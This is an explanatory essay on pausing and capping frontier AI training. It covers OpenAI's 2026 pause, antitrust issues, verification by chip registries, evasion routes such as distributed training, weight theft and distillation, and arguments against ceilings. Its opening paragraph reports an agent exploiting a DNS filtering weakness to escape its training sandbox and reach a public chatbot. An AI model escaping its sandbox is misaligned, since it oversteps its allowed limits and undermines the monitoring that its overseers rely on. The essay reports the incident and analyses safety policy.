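The September pause followed another escape. On the 20th, an agent assigned to retrieve information found a weakness in how its training sandbox filtered DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models and stopped running them with tools, but ChatGPT and the public programming interface kept working.

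OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* puts the pause at 11 days. It lasted six days counting from the public announcement on 25 September.

OpenAI described the cost only in general terms. It abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned a new one with more alignment measures. It had written in August that tighter security brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and that monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitored. Altman and Brockman later said the company had lost ground to competitors because of the September pause.

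While OpenAI paused training of stronger models, its customers could keep using the existing ones. A capability ceiling would require roughly the same arrangement for much longer. But OpenAI tied the pause to safeguards instead of a level of capability, and it alone decided when the safeguards were good enough. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge.

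### Stopping alone and agreeing to stop

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the AI company employees' letter mentioned at the beginning, describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally. It asks for an international effort to develop tools for pacing, not for a pause now. One signer, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government became involved.

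Voluntary mechanisms may conflict with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they offer. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for slowing AI from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. It is hard to bring such a claim against a company that pauses on its own. The common limits on pretraining loss that Pachocki proposed would be much more open to antitrust challenge if companies adopted them by private agreement.

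Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work does not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*, published in November, most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law imposing the same limit on every company would avoid most of the antitrust difficulty, because the companies would not have to agree with one another on anything.

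How much force such a law or treaty would need depends partly on what each side would do if the others complied. Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing ahead whatever the other does. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks this may be too pessimistic. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) compares AI development to a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does.

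In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose the country assigns a value of 1 to a future in which it leads, 0.75 to one that neither country dominates, 0.5 to one in which its rival leads, and 0 to extinction.

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
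| Country rushes and gets there first | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

The country should match its rival's choice to wait or rush, so a government that expects its rival to cheat may rush and give the rival a reason to do the same. With these values, a treaty would mainly have to reassure each side that the other will wait.

Carlsmith concedes that the argument fails if one side does not believe in the danger, because that side would rush regardless and would not want an agreement. Trump may not believe in the danger. In September he agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. But according to Condon, Trump thinks the fears are overblown, and he told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes" while it was leading China.

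### Counting chips and checking large runs

An international limit would have to work between governments that distrust each other. Most proposals start with chips because few companies can make them. In a chip registry, the manufacturer would record the serial number and buyer of every advanced chip, and owners would report each sale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres and compare the chips there with the registry. They could calculate the largest possible training run from the number of chips and the time since the last visit, then ask the owner to account for that much computation.

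Technical devices could reduce the need for visits. Carlsmith points to several that Aguirre discusses, including chips that report their location, connect only to approved chips, or produce evidence of the training they were used for.

Even a small error in the registry could leave enough chips untracked to reach a compute limit. Suppose the registry is meant to cover the equivalent of 10 million H100s and misses 1% of them. At the rate used earlier, the missing 100,000 chips could reach Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP in just under four months, and MIRI's limit of 10^24 in about three hours. A hidden site that size would draw well over 100 megawatts, so satellite images or electricity records would probably reveal it. But 1,000 chips would fit in an ordinary building and could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. A higher limit is therefore much easier to verify than a lower one, though it also permits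 more capable models.

A government could also expel the inspectors. Carlsmith thinks that a treaty might need to be backed by the threat of cyberattacks or military strikes, and that its members might even build approved data centres in places that are easy to attack. He acknowledges that such threats increase the risk of war between great powers.

Research on better algorithms is harder to detect, since it needs much less equipment than a large training run. Carlsmith compares the problem to the Biological Weapons Convention, which lacked effective verification and did not stop the Soviet Union from running a huge secret weapons programme for years. If the leading developer pauses and a hidden project keeps improving its methods, the time until the project catches up is

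years = ln(1 / project's share of the leader's compute) / ln(yearly efficiency gain)

Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. The table also shows the tenfold gain that Ho considers most likely for all training.

| Hidden project's compute | Catches up at 2.8× a year | Catches up at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
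| 10% of the leader's | 2.2 years | 1 year |
| 1% of the leader's | 4.4 years | 2 years |

The calculation assumes that the project starts with the leader's best methods and that progress continues at the old rate. The second assumption is doubtful for a small group with little compute for experiments, though AI researchers could make up some of the difference. Carlsmith expects that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, especially if it kept tightening the compute limit. He thinks algorithmic progress could prevent a pause from lasting decades.

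### What inspectors could miss

A developer could avoid building a conspicuous data centre by training one model across many small sites. Chips in a normal training run exchange results at almost every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train alone for many steps before the sites combine their changes, so ordinary internet connections can be enough. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, this way on a trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, enough that the MIRI draft would require the developer to declare it.

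A hundred sites with sixteen H100s each would all be small enough to escape monitoring under that draft. Working together, they could reach its 10^24 FLOP limit in about a week at full efficiency, or in ten weeks at a tenth of that. Someone would still have to buy 1,600 chips, so a registry that covered small purchases might reveal the project, especially if related companies had to report their chips together.

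Someone who steals a model's parameters can skip the training run that a compute limit restricts. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each is a one-terabyte file, which takes a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Chip inspectors would see nothing unusual, and the thief could then improve the model with post-training. Enforcing a compute limit therefore includes protecting the parameters of existing models, which becomes more important as those models get further ahead of what others may legally train.

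Distillation is slower than theft but requires only ordinary access to a model. Wide deployment helps the distiller, who can spread requests over many customer accounts. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", and also quotes a rival open letter that defends learning from and building on existing technology as a driver of innovation. Because distillation mostly helps developers catch up, it threatens a ceiling set below existing models more than one set at the frontier. It could also give a hidden project a better start.

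Open-weight models are harder to control because nobody can recall them once they are released. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best ones trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. If the lag is still only months, governments that set a ceiling at today's frontier would soon have to stop open-weight developers everywhere from crossing it. A ceiling below the best open-weight model already released would bind only people who chose to obey it. If open-weight models keep improving at their recent pace, the lowest ceiling that could bind everyone will rise by about three points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) each quarter that governments wait.

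In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI expects advanced cyber capabilities to spread beyond a few leading American companies before long. Chip controls could still limit how many copies of a downloaded model a group can run and how much it can retrain the model. They would do little to stop a person from running a few copies.

### The case against having a ceiling

Even an enforceable ceiling might do more harm than good, because it would withhold whatever medicine, science or wealth only stronger models could provide. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that considers only the interests of people alive today. If safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen their lives, some of them would die during each year of delay before they could benefit. Waiting then benefits them as a group only while it reduces the risk from superintelligence fast enough to make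 up for those deaths. Bostrom concludes that a delay of more than a few years would rarely be worthwhile, even if the initial risk were very high.

Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75% a year. If one year of safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 17%, a person's chance of living to see safe superintelligence rises from 80% to 82.4% (0.9925 × 83%). If a second year would reduce the risk only to 16.5%, waiting again would lower the chance for someone who survived the first year from 83% to 82.9%. Bostrom uses a yearly risk of death of 2.5%, which Carlsmith thinks is too high. At that rate, even the first year of waiting would raise the chance by less than one point.

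Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight and thinks a delay of at least several years is justified if governments can coordinate well. But he rejects the demand that developers prove their systems safe before anyone lifts a limit, because the world faces pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers while it waits. He also thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake. His argument therefore supports a temporary ceiling much better than a permanent one. People would lose less under a ceiling that allowed wider use than under a general shutdown, because they could keep finding new applications for existing models.

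A ceiling could also help whoever ignores it. Authoritarian countries might gain lasting military and economic dominance if only democratic countries limited their companies. Carlsmith thinks some advocates of AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this risk. An agreement could in principle stop every country at its current level, but he expects that in practice the leading countries would probably lose part of their lead.

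Raising the ceiling later could expose more secrets. An international body might need to see a developer's most valuable methods to judge whether a new model was safe, and each government would suspect the body's staff of passing those methods to its rivals. A leak would also help any hidden projects and so shorten the time a limit could last. Carlsmith suggests that AI-assisted evaluation or more neutral evaluators might help, but he has no firm solution.

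Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. A national regulator can control a technology without owning it, just as the US aviation authority certifies aircraft without building any. No comparable neutral authority exists between countries, so enforcement might depend on a single international AI project or on one country with overwhelming military strength. To be confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms, governments would need surveillance that Carlsmith finds much more frightening than chip inspections. But he argues that unrestrained AI development may also concentrate power, and that independent oversight bodies and expiry dates could make abuse less likely. The governments that these safeguards were meant to restrain would have to keep them in place.

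The remaining objection is that capability could jump when a ceiling ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly increase capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to. Suppose a limit on training lasts three years, while chips and methods keep improving fifteenfold a year, the rate calculated earlier. Developers could then multiply their effective compute by 15^3, or about 3,400, as soon as the limit ended. A limit that also slowed research and chip production would create a smaller overhang.

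*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (Heninger, 2023) found no precedents in other technologies. The possible precedent at OpenAI in 2026 is loose, because the company was legally free to train larger models.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* replies that a pause still delays dangerous abilities in many cases. Suppose that without a limit, a dangerous ability would arrive at the end of 2028. If a limit lasts from the start of 2027 to the end of 2029 and developers then need six months to catch up, the ability arrives in mid-2030. Safety researchers gain a year and a half, but the public has only six months, instead of two years, to adjust to rapid progress. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much researchers can learn from the models they already have.

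Carlsmith would restrain development at each new level of capability until developers met the safety standard for moving to the next. Raising a ceiling in steps like this would spread out the jump in capability, as long as developers with unused methods did not break the limit before the next step.
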